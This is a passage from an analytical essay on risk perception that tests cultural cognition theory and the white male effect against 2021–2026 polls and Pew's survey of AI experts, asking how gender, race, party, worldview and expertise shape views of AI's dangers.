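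This study measured party and ideology, though the researchers mention that the worldview scales gave a stronger version of the same result. The central estimate, the extra gap among numerate people, was imprecise. It was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as low as 4.

Most later tests have not supported the finding that numerate people are more biased. In 2017 Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. That doubt applies less to Persson and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) with a sample large enough to detect the effect and a plan of analysis set in advance. They did not reproduce the finding either. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand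 (2023) also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of table for the effect of refugees on crime and found that numeracy reduced the bias.

The survey pattern has held up better, at least for some subjects. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change, stem cells and human evolution, but found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Knowledge may therefore go with wider disagreement only on subjects that are already publicly disputed. There is only weak evidence that clever people become more divided by misusing their skill with numbers.

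### Objections to the theory

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long argued that cultural theory explains very little of the variance in perceived risk, typically less than a tenth. He was criticizing Dake's scales, and Kahan's have done better in the United States, though not consistently. Kahan's scales added 29 percentage points to the variance explained for climate change and 13 for guns, but only 6 for nuclear power, 6 for the set of environmental risks and 3 for abortion. The climate and nuclear figures look larger because they come from an analysis that did not control for political leaning. American parties had fought over climate change and guns for years, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide for a technology without that history.

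Another objection is that the scales partly measure the attitudes they are supposed to explain. Dake's egalitarianism scale included complaints about technological growth and the misuse of expert knowledge, so a high score already implied some distrust of technology. Kahan's scales avoid this, but other overlaps remain. The 2004 gun index included two questions about gun control in general, and someone who thinks the government interferes too much will probably dislike gun control whatever they believe about the danger of guns. This may be one reason worldviews explained so much there. But the overlap can't account for everything. The hierarchy statements mention neither industry nor the environment, yet hierarchy predicted views on climate change better than individualism did.

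The scales also work poorly in other countries. Sjöberg found that Dake's statements, once translated, gave unreliable results and did not predict perceived risk as the theory says they should. Kahan expects the newer American scales to fail the same test, but he thinks the test is unreasonable because a Swede may attach no particular meaning to a complaint about "welfare cheats". He says researchers should write new statements for each country. He adds that the disputed hazards may also differ, since hierarchical people in England need not feel the same way about guns as hierarchical Americans do. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can always explain away a negative result if both the measure and the prediction can change with the country.

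The most serious gap is in the evidence that worldviews cause beliefs about risk, because no one can assign people a worldview at random. Researchers randomised what people read in the nanotechnology experiment and the labels on a table in the gun experiment. But the participants already had their values, which are linked to other things such as where they live and which news they follow. Some cultural theorists doubt that worldviews belong to individuals at all. The anthropologist Steve Rayner suggested that institutions have outlooks, which people adopt and drop as they move between home, work and elsewhere. Kahan thinks this is wrong but could be tested by moving people at random between settings such as a university and a nuclear plant. Polling the people already there would not settle it, because people choose workplaces that suit them. The same problem arises at AI companies, where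 employees' views may be a result of working there or a reason they joined.

### Disagreement without a motive

Even if values do lead people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence, those people may all want to be right but disagree about which sources to believe. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argued that this explanation fits most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change equally well.

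This can happen under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose two people each put the chance that a technology is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and both read a report warning of the danger. How much each should revise that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a report if the technology is dangerous divided by its probability if the technology is not.

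The first reader trusts the publisher and thinks the report is five times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 5 gives 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%. The second reader thinks the publisher raises alarms to attract funding, and does so slightly more often when there is nothing real to report. This reader thinks the report is 0.8 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 0.8 to 9 and the probability falls to about 8%. The two readers started with the same estimate of the danger, read the same report and applied the same rule correctly, and they ended 28 percentage points apart even though neither wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

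The nanotechnology results could have come about in this way if egalitarian communitarians had learned to distrust industry's assurances and hierarchical individualists had learned to distrust warnings. The gun experiment is harder to explain like this, because the researchers asked only what the numbers in the table showed, and trust should not affect the arithmetic. Still, someone who is sure that a gun ban cannot reduce crime has more reason to recheck a table that seems to show that it did than one that seems to confirm the belief.

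Researchers need to know what people believed beforehand to separate the two explanations. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how likely various politically charged claims were to be true, gave them imperfect but informative evidence, and asked again. They compared the new answers with the ones Bayes' rule would give. More analytical people gave answers closer to those, and the researchers found little sign that analytical thinking increased political bias.

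A defender of cultural cognition can answer that the Bayesian account leaves the second reader's distrust of the publisher unexplained. The reader may distrust it because its previous warnings were false, which is ordinary learning, or because people like its staff are on the other side, in which case identity may be influencing the reader's judgment through trust. Kahan thinks people put more faith in experts who seem to share their values. The disagreement is therefore largely about where trust comes from, which most surveys of risk perception don't measure.

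### Four predictions about AI

Applying the white male effect and cultural cognition to AI leads to four predictions. All four are consistent with Bayesian reasoning, so even if they come true, they would not show that anyone is engaging in motivated reasoning.

1. **White men see less danger in AI than other people do.** This extends the original survey finding to a new hazard. Since the evidence for it is mainly American, the prediction is firmest for the United States.

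2. **Hierarchical individualists see less danger in AI, and egalitarian communitarians see more.** This assumes that people think of AI as a product of industry, which regulation would restrain. If they came to see it mainly as a threat to traditional roles and authority, the theory could predict the opposite, so researchers have to say in advance which meaning they expect AI to have.

3. **Worldview accounts for the demographic gaps.** Once researchers control for worldview, differences by race and gender should shrink to almost nothing. In the 2004 survey this happened with race for environmental risks, but most of the gender gap remained until the researchers separated out the hierarchical white men.

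4. **Greater expertise widens the gap between worldviews.** People who know the most about AI should be more divided by their values than people who know little. This has the weakest support of the four. The rival prediction is that people with different values come closer together as they learn more about AI.

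## Do gender, race and worldview divide the public over AI?

The first three predictions concern people at large, and several polls from 2026 bear on them. In February the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, questioned 5,119 American adults from a panel that it recruits at random. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, reported what effect these people expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years:

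| Group | Negative | Positive | Both equally | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Men | 36% | 22% | 30% | 12% |
| Women | 43% | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 37% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
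| Democrat or leaning Democratic | 43% | 14% | 30% | 13% |

### Gender

Men were twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect, but only seven percentage points less likely to expect a negative one. Women were also more pessimistic about their own lives. A third expected AI to affect them badly and 17% expected it to affect them well, while men were split almost evenly. Most women (68%) and most men (58%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

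These gaps explain little of the variance in people's answers. If we count an answer as 1 when the person expects a positive effect and 0 otherwise, men average 0.22 and women 0.11, and the overall average is about 0.165. Each gender's average is 0.055 from the overall average, so the variance between genders is 0.055², or 0.003. The total variance is 0.165 × 0.835, or 0.138, so gender explains about 2% of it. The same calculation gives about 1% for the question about speed and half a percent for expecting a negative effect. In the 1992–93 survey, being a white man explained 11%. But that figure was for an average over 25 hazards, which smooths out much of the randomness in single answers, so the real difference between the two surveys is probably smaller than these percentages suggest.

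Women's lesser familiarity with AI explains little of the gap. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 39% of men and 28% of women used chatbots in 2024, but by 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%. Men are still more likely to use them daily, and more men have heard a lot about AI (55%, against 41% of women). Among people who have heard a lot, 20% expect a positive effect, compared with 13% of those who have heard a little. If that 7-point difference applied to the extra 14 percentage points of men who have heard a lot, it would account for about one point of the 11-point gap.

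The size and direction of the gender gap depend on the fear being measured. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men's and women's scores on nine kinds of attitude to AI. Women scored slightly higher on fear that machines will revolt against people (3.10 versus 2.95), but men scored slightly higher on anxiety about losing jobs to AI (2.95 versus 2.83) and about interacting with AI. The test statistics imply that gender explained about 0.4% of the variance in fear of a revolt and a similar share in job anxiety.

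### Risk aversion and exposure

Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and four colleagues tried to find out why women are more sceptical. In November 2023 they surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, the participants belonged to an opt-in YouGov panel. They had therefore volunteered to take surveys and were not a random sample.

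Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Women's average was 11% higher, as news reports said, but the gap is about half a point on the scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a plausible value for such a scale, gender would explain about 1% of the variance.

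The researchers measured two possible causes: risk aversion and exposure, meaning how much a person stands to lose if AI changes the labour market. To measure risk aversion, they asked participants to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classified anyone who chose the certain money as risk-averse. More women than men chose it. They measured exposure mainly by education, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily, and also looked at the risks to particular jobs. Women without a degree were more exposed than men without one because more of them do clerical and administrative work.

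People without a degree saw more risk in AI than graduates did, but women saw more risk than men at each level of education. The gender gap appeared only among people who preferred the certain money, while men and women who took the gamble rated the risk of AI about equally.

The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment in which participants read about an employer considering generative AI. They varied the probability that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. When net job gains were certain, women supported adoption nearly as much as men did. At 30%, support averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women became more supportive of government regulation as job losses became more likely, while men's views on regulation barely changed.

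In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, Magistro interprets the gap as the result of an aversion to uncertainty. If identity-protective cognition were the cause, and men played down the dangers of AI because technology gives them status, men who gamble should do so at least as much as men who don't, and a gap should remain between male and female gamblers. Answers to open questions also fit Magistro's interpretation. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what the benefits of AI were, which suggests uncertainty more than hostility.

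The experiment is weaker evidence against the identity explanation than it seems. A story that guarantees more jobs leaves no danger to exaggerate or deny, so the gap could disappear under either explanation. The researchers also did not assign people to be risk-averse, and upbringing may affect attitudes to both gambles and technology. But the result for people who took the gamble does favour risk aversion, at least for AI at work. The result may not apply to fear of catastrophe, which has little to do with anyone's own job.

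### Race

The racial differences in Pew's survey also mostly run against a white male effect, which would require white men to see less danger than non-white men. White adults were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (43%), ahead of Hispanic (36%), Black (35%) and Asian adults (24%). White adults were also the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally. Majorities in every group thought AI was advancing too quickly, but the majority was smallest among Black adults.

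Other polls had similar results. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to say the use of AI is moving too fast. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that voters of colour generally had a more positive view of AI. So on these general questions, minorities in the United States are no more worried about AI than white people, and are often less worried.

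White men could still be unusually calm if white women were unusually worried. Checking this requires figures broken down by both race and gender, and ordinary polls include too few people to make those figures reliable. For example, AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, includes 185 Black respondents, about 70 of them men. Any percentage for those men would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and for the roughly 26 Hispanic men it would be about 19 points.

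Pew's separate figures for race and gender put some limits on the answer. If the seven-point gender gap in negative expectations were the same in every racial group, about 39.5% of white men would expect AI to harm society. That would be about the same as the share of Black and Hispanic women (roughly 39%) and higher than the share of Black and Hispanic men (roughly 32%).

White men would be less pessimistic than Black adults as a whole only if fewer than 35% of white men expected harm, which would require more than 51% of white women to expect it. The gender gap among white adults would then be over 16 points. White adults make up about three-fifths of the population, and the gender gap among all adults is only seven points, so men of other races would have to be more pessimistic than women of other races by six or seven points. This is possible, but the surveys of the 1990s found nothing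 like it. Most likely, the gender half of the white male effect applies to AI and the racial half does not.

The reason for the racial gap is less clear. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to say they were not sure, but the gap remains when those people are left out. Of the remaining adults, 49% of white adults expected harm, compared with 43% of Black and 44% of Hispanic adults. Age and politics don't explain the gap either, because both would suggest more worry among minorities. Adults under 30 are more negative about AI than older people, and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans. Democrats are slightly more negative than Republicans, and most Black Americans are Democrats.

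The explanations for the original effect also fail to explain attitudes to AI. Black and Hispanic people took fewer risks than white people in the lottery experiment by Dariel and colleagues, so they should be more worried about AI if risk aversion explained attitudes to it in general. Economic vulnerability does seem to matter, since 33% of people with high incomes expected AI to harm society, compared with about 40% of everyone else. But Black and Hispanic Americans are less pessimistic than white Americans despite having lower incomes on average and reporting more discrimination, so something else must outweigh the effects of risk aversion and vulnerability.

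Asian adults differ most from the other groups. They were the only group in which more people expected AI to help them than to harm them (41% to 20%), and 70% of them use chatbots, compared with about half of the other groups. They were still more optimistic after Pew controlled for gender, age, income and education. Similarly, in the 1997–98 survey, Asian men rated some hazards lower than white men did.

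### Worldview

In the spring of 2021, Matthew O'Shaughnessy, Daniel Schiff and three colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults about AI, using questions adapted from Kahan's. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested four values. Individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. The other two were general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology. The researchers estimated how much of the variance in five opinions they could explain with demographic facts such as age, gender, race, income and political orientation, and how much more they could explain by adding all four values:

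| Opinion | Variance explained without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| I support the use of AI | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Values seem to matter a good deal for regulation, and the tiny increase in explained variance for the use of AI probably understates their importance there. The model for the last three opinions also included the perceived benefits of AI, and people who expect to benefit from AI naturally support its use. Values could therefore affect support for use through expected benefits, without adding much on their own. The first two rows suggest that this happens, because adding values doubled the explained variance in those rows.

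The larger increases, however, overstate the importance of cultural worldview. To measure techno-skepticism, the researchers asked people whether they agreed that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and whether they felt uncomfortable about new technologies. Someone who agrees has already given most of their opinion of AI, so these answers predict the answers about AI but do little to explain where either comes from. Because the researchers added all four values at once, the increase of about 12 percentage points for regulation is in effect the most that Kahan's two scales could have contributed.

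The scales also did not fit the second prediction. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as expected, but so were egalitarians, although cultural cognition predicts that they will distrust a product of industry. The researchers suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken some of the hierarchies that egalitarians dislike. An applicant who expects a prejudiced loan officer might prefer a computer. The researchers point out that this expectation would conflict with the growing evidence of bias in automated decisions. It could also help to explain why Black and Hispanic adults are less negative about AI than their other characteristics would suggest, though nobody has shown that it does.

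Another possible reason is statistical. The model compared egalitarians with other people who were equally sceptical of technology, and one statement used to measure that scepticism was that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. Egalitarian suspicion of industry, which is what Douglas and Wildavsky had in mind, may therefore have counted as techno-skepticism. With techno-skepticism held constant, egalitarianism could have been associated with favourable views of AI even if egalitarians as a group did not view AI favourably. The study is better evidence that the theory doesn't carry over simply to AI than that the theory is wrong.

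Its measure of risk aversion also gave a strange result. People who said they avoided risks in everyday life were more supportive of AI, whereas Magistro's risk-averse women were more sceptical. Here too, the model had already controlled for techno-skepticism. The two measures may also capture different things, since one is a lifestyle questionnaire and the other is a single choice between $1,000 and a gamble. Until someone uses both on the same people, the claim that risk aversion makes people wary of AI depends heavily on that one choice.

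The third prediction, that worldview would account for the demographic gaps, failed in this study, at least for gender. Men expected more benefit from AI than women did and supported its use more, even after the researchers controlled for all four values.

Opinions also varied with what the AI was for. Participants read short descriptions of six uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, with an argument for and against each. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of using it to predict crime or control weapons. This fits the idea that a technology divides people according to what it means to them, since predictive policing upholds order and authority in a way that film recommendations don't. However, egalitarians were more favourable even to autonomous weapons, possibly because they had read in the description that these weapons would put fewer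 soldiers in danger.

Participants gave all these answers before ChatGPT was released. The researchers introduced AI to them as something that identifies people in photos, diagnoses skin cancer and blocks spam. The results are therefore weak evidence of how worldview affects fear of a powerful system that escapes control.

### Party

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, reported that more conservative people saw more risk in AI for medical diagnosis and in driverless cars. The standardised coefficients were 0.14 and 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For AI in general the coefficient was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

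By late 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, but most Americans shared the worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Concern about the speed was bipartisan, and few people thought either party had an advantage in dealing with AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to want a slower pace, but majorities in every group wanted caution.

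Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry at all. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If the two parties are equally large, party explains about 6% of the variance in Democrats' and Republicans' answers, more than gender explains on any of Pew's questions. In February, the parties had differed by only six points on Pew's milder question about whether AI will affect society badly, and party explains less than half a percent of the variance there. Pollsters can therefore report that concern about AI crosses party lines if they count everyone who is worried, or that it divides the parties if they count only those who are very worried.

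### Fear of extinction and dislike of AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of Americans must hold both views. People who fear for humanity may not be thinking of AI acting on its own. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

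Republicans tend to view AI more favourably than Democrats do, and independents tend to view it least favourably. Navigator Research found that Republicans viewed AI favourably by a margin of 17 points and Democrats by 2, while independents viewed it unfavourably by 8. It noted that the parties differed less over AI than over most other issues. Views were more negative in a Fox News poll, in which 53% of Republicans had a favourable view, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. Republicans also trusted AI more than Democrats did in a February poll by YouGov (2026), but most people in every party did not trust it.

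Fear that AI will end humanity became partisan only recently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. If the two groups are equally large, ideology explained almost none of the variance in worry across them in 2023 and about 3% in 2026.

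Cultural cognition theory could account for this timing. AI would at first have been like nanotechnology, a subject on which people's opinions did not reveal which side they were on, and would later have become a marker of political identity. The second prediction also fits opinion in 2026 better than in 2021, if conservatives can stand in for hierarchical individualists. But liberals became more worried, and conservatives did not become less worried, which one might have expected if they were protecting their identity by dismissing the danger. Liberals may have reacted to news that conservatives discounted, or they may simply have trusted the people in charge less.

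There is some evidence for the second possibility, that worry depends on who governs. Pew asked people in 2024 and 2026 whether they had confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats also became less confident than Republicans that companies would develop AI responsibly, although the parties had hardly differed on this in 2024. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so Democrats who distrust him have a reason to think the danger has grown, whatever their cultural worldview. A Democratic president who favoured rapid development would help separate the two explanations. Republicans should then become the more worried party if worry depends on who governs, but the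 present gap should remain if it depends on worldview.

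## Do men and women who work on AI judge its dangers differently?

Among the American public, women are somewhat less hopeful about AI than men. If a lack of knowledge explained this difference, it should shrink or vanish among people who work on AI. In the 1990s, researchers tested that idea on older hazards and found that women with scientific training still saw more risk than their male colleagues.

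### Toxicologists and nuclear risk

*Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a 1993 survey of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, whose members study the harmful effects of chemicals. Of the 490 members, 150 took part, and about 77% of those were men. Participants rated 38 hazards on the same four-point scale as the original white male effect survey. For 36 of the 38, toxicologists were less likely than the Canadian public to choose "high". Yet female toxicologists still tended to give moderate or high ratings more often than male toxicologists, especially to asbestos and breast implants.

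Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, found the same among 312 British toxicologists, two-thirds of them men. Women were more likely than men to rate 27 of 29 hazards as moderate or high. The gap was widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors, which toxicologists don't specialise in, and there was none for chemical pollution in the workplace, which is close to their main subject. It's unclear from the two surveys whether expertise closes the gap on the topics it covers. It might have done so in Britain, but in Canada asbestos and chemical pollution had some of the widest gaps.

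Men and women may mean different things by "moderate", but a technical task in both surveys partly avoids this problem. The toxicologists read results from four animal experiments on an unnamed chemical and judged how strongly each one indicated that the chemical caused cancer. Everyone had the same data and the same official definitions of "clear", "some" and "equivocal" evidence. In Canada, being a woman was one of four characteristics that predicted seeing stronger evidence, and together the four explained about 16% of the variance. The British survey had twice as many participants, but Slovic and colleagues did not list gender among the characteristics associated with this judgement. So there is good evidence that male and female toxicologists rate hazards differently, but only weak evidence that they read the same data differently.

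There is a similar precedent in nuclear technology. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) reports on a large postal survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. The men saw substantially less nuclear risk than the women. Neither the amount of scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference.

Risk perception also varied by field. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The 1997 study found that the effects of gender and field were additive: women saw more risk than men in the same field, and life scientists saw more risk than other scientists of the same gender. Women being more common in the life sciences therefore doesn't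 fully explain the gender gap.

Some surveys of experts have found no gender gap. These precedents show only that a gap can persist after years of training, and that any study of AI experts has to consider their field as well as their gender.

### A wider gap among AI experts

The best evidence on AI comes from McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published at AI conferences and whose work related to AI. It put the same questions to 5,410 American adults:

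| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 19% | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| Negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
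| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |

The gap between men and women in positive expectations was 27 percentage points among experts and 10 among the public (Pew's 2026 survey found almost the same gap among the public). The gap was also larger among experts when measured by odds, so the public's low share of positive answers does not fully explain the difference. The odds of being positive were 3.0 times as high for male experts as for female experts, and 2.1 times as high for men as for women among the public.

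Most of the 27-point gap reflects mixed feelings among the women, who were 17 points more likely than the men to expect equal amounts of good and bad and 11 points more likely to expect a negative effect. Female experts were also much more hopeful than men in the general public. On this question, working in AI therefore makes a larger difference than gender, though people who already liked AI may have been more likely to go into it.

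The women were far more concerned than the men about bias, misuse of personal data and people getting inaccurate information from AI, but about equally concerned about job losses and AI being used to impersonate people. A general aversion to risk would not obviously produce this pattern. Magistro's survey of the public linked the gender gap to risk aversion about AI at work, but AI experts may feel that their own jobs are safe.

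Cultural cognition is also hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that the gender gap is wider among AI experts than among the public. Kahan traces the gender gap in risk perception to hierarchical men gaining more status from industry than hierarchical women do. Women who publish at AI conferences gain status from AI just as their male colleagues do, so the theory would suggest a narrower gap among experts.

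The explanation based on power fits the evidence better. Half of the male experts but only 27% of the female experts thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well. For men's experiences and views, the figures were 73% of the men and 86% of the women. Women who think that designers overlook people like them have a reason to expect less from AI, and especially to worry about bias. But nobody has shown that the experts who think designers overlook women are the same ones who expect less from AI or worry about bias.

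### Could the sample have produced the gap?

Pew emailed most of the 8,377 people on its list, and 12% of the list completed the survey. No census of AI experts exists, so Pew could not weight the answers to match the profession, and the results describe only those who replied. If the about 210 women and 750 men who replied were a random sample, I estimate that the usual margin of error would put the gap between 20 and 34 points. But the sample was not random, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

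The 21 conferences also differed widely. They included NeurIPS, a leading technical conference; trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit; and FAccT, where researchers discuss fairness and accountability. If women more often work on AI's social harms, and people who study harms are more pessimistic, part of the gap between men and women may be a difference between fields. Pew broke the answers down by gender, age and type of employer, but not by field or conference, so its report can't show whether this is so.

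Field could plausibly explain a good part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if men and women were extraordinarily separated by field. In a made-up example, 65% of experts in technical fields expect a positive effect, compared with 20% of those who study social harms, and men and women in the same field do not differ. To produce Pew's figures, about 64% of the women but only 4% of the men would have to study social harms. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men studied social harms, field would account for 13.5 of the 27 points. Gender and field had additive effects on scientists' views of nuclear risk, which also suggests that some of the gap would remain within fields.

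Even if differences in field accounted for the whole gap between men and women, working in a field might not cause the worry. Someone may choose to study biased algorithms because they already worry about them.

Age is a less promising explanation. A positive effect was expected by 57% of experts under 30, 56% of those aged 30 to 44 and 54% of older experts. Differences this small could not create a 27-point gap, however unevenly men and women were spread across the age groups.

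### Are white men responsible?

The survey included roughly 20 Black experts (2% of the sample) and 50 Hispanic experts (5%), too few for Pew to report results by race. Half of the experts were Asian, and only 32% were white.

That mix is still enough to test one version of the white male effect. In the 1992–93 survey of the public, non-white men answered much as women did, and white men answered differently. If the same were true of AI experts, about 36% of the non-white men would expect a positive effect, like the women, and white men would have to raise the figure for all men to 63%. Even if every white expert in the survey were a man, about 98% of them would have to expect a positive effect. If white people made up the same share of the men as of the whole sample, more than 100% of the white men would have to, which is impossible.

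So many of the non-white men, most of whom were presumably Asian, were very likely also more hopeful than the women. This fits the public surveys, in which Asian Americans were the most positive group. It is unknown whether white and Asian men differ in how hopeful they are.

### How much does gender explain?

The explained variance of a yes-or-no answer depends on three numbers: the share of men in the sample (*m*), the gap between men and women (*d*) and the overall share who answer yes (*p*). The formula is

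*m*(1 − *m*)*d*² ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

The top line is the variance between men and women, and the bottom line is the total variance. Pew's totals imply that about 74% of the experts were men, since with that share the 63% for men and 36% for women average to the 56% for all experts. The report's appendix confirms the 74% but lists only 21% as women, leaving 5% in neither group.

If we count only men and women, *m* is 0.78, *d* is 0.27 and *p* is 0.57. The variance between genders is 0.0125 and the total variance is 0.245, so gender explains about 5% of the variance. If we count everyone not listed as a man as a woman, that share rises to just under 6%. Among the public in the same study, gender explains about 2%.

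On other questions, gender explains a similar or smaller share of the variance in experts' answers: about 5% on whether they think they will ever trust AI with important decisions (58% of men and 30% of women do), 4% on whether they are more excited than concerned about AI, and less than 2% on whether they expect it to have a negative effect on the country. Gender therefore predicts experts' enthusiasm better than their pessimism.

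These percentages are low partly because the field has so few women. With equal numbers of men and women and the same 27-point gap, gender would explain about 7% of the variance in positive expectations. The imbalance also explains why men made up roughly two-thirds of the experts who expected a negative effect, even though women were about twice as likely to expect one.

The shortage of women also makes experts as a group look more optimistic. If half of the sample had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%. Among the public, 17% expected one, so gender balance would remove only about a sixth of the 39-point difference between experts and the public.

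### Employers

Experts' answers to one question differed clearly by type of employer. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. By the same formula, type of employer explains about 3% of the variance in these two groups' answers.

Employer had a much smaller effect on general outlook. Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts, a gap that explains about half a percent of the variance. The shares who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI also differed by only eight points. Employer can't be the main reason for the 27-point gender gap in optimism, because even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university, the difference between employers would account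 for only eight of those points.

Company experts may trust companies because they have seen the safeguards from the inside, because they want to think well of their employer, or because people who distrust companies don't join them. Pew's figures are compatible with all three explanations. Surveys of toxicologists are more revealing because they measured views on a scientific inference as well as trust. The table shows how many agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans. The American figures come from an earlier survey by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic.

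| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the most doubtful in all three countries, although the Canadian and British differences are small enough that either could be due to chance. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. This makes the pattern more suspicious, because the industry toxicologists had more faith than academics in animal tests in general but less faith in a test that found cancer.

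This looks like motivated reasoning, since such a finding is bad news for a chemical company, but there is also a respectable scientific reason for treating the two cases differently. Animals in these experiments receive very high doses, which can cause cancers that ordinary exposure would not, and 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that this leads animal studies to overestimate the risk to humans. Those in industry had more experience of testing and may have been more aware of the problem. Government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also trusted a positive cancer result less than animal tests in general.

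Gender was also correlated with employer, since women made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. Even if industry toxicologists gave moderate or high ratings 20 percentage points less often than everyone else, this imbalance would create a gender gap of only about three points, but several of the differences of opinion between men and women in that survey were at least ten points.

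### What about catastrophe?

There is much less evidence about men's and women's views of catastrophe than about their general optimism, which is not the same as a low P(doom). Pew asked how likely AI was to cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. A fifth of experts thought it extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public. In discussing this question, McClain and colleagues compared experts with the public, but not male experts with female experts.

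The gender gap on a related question, whether AI will have a negative effect on the country, gives a rough estimate. If the odds ratio between women and men were the same for major harm, about 17% of male experts and 31% of female experts would have called major harm likely, and gender would explain about 2% of the variance. "Major harm" is also much broader than human extinction.

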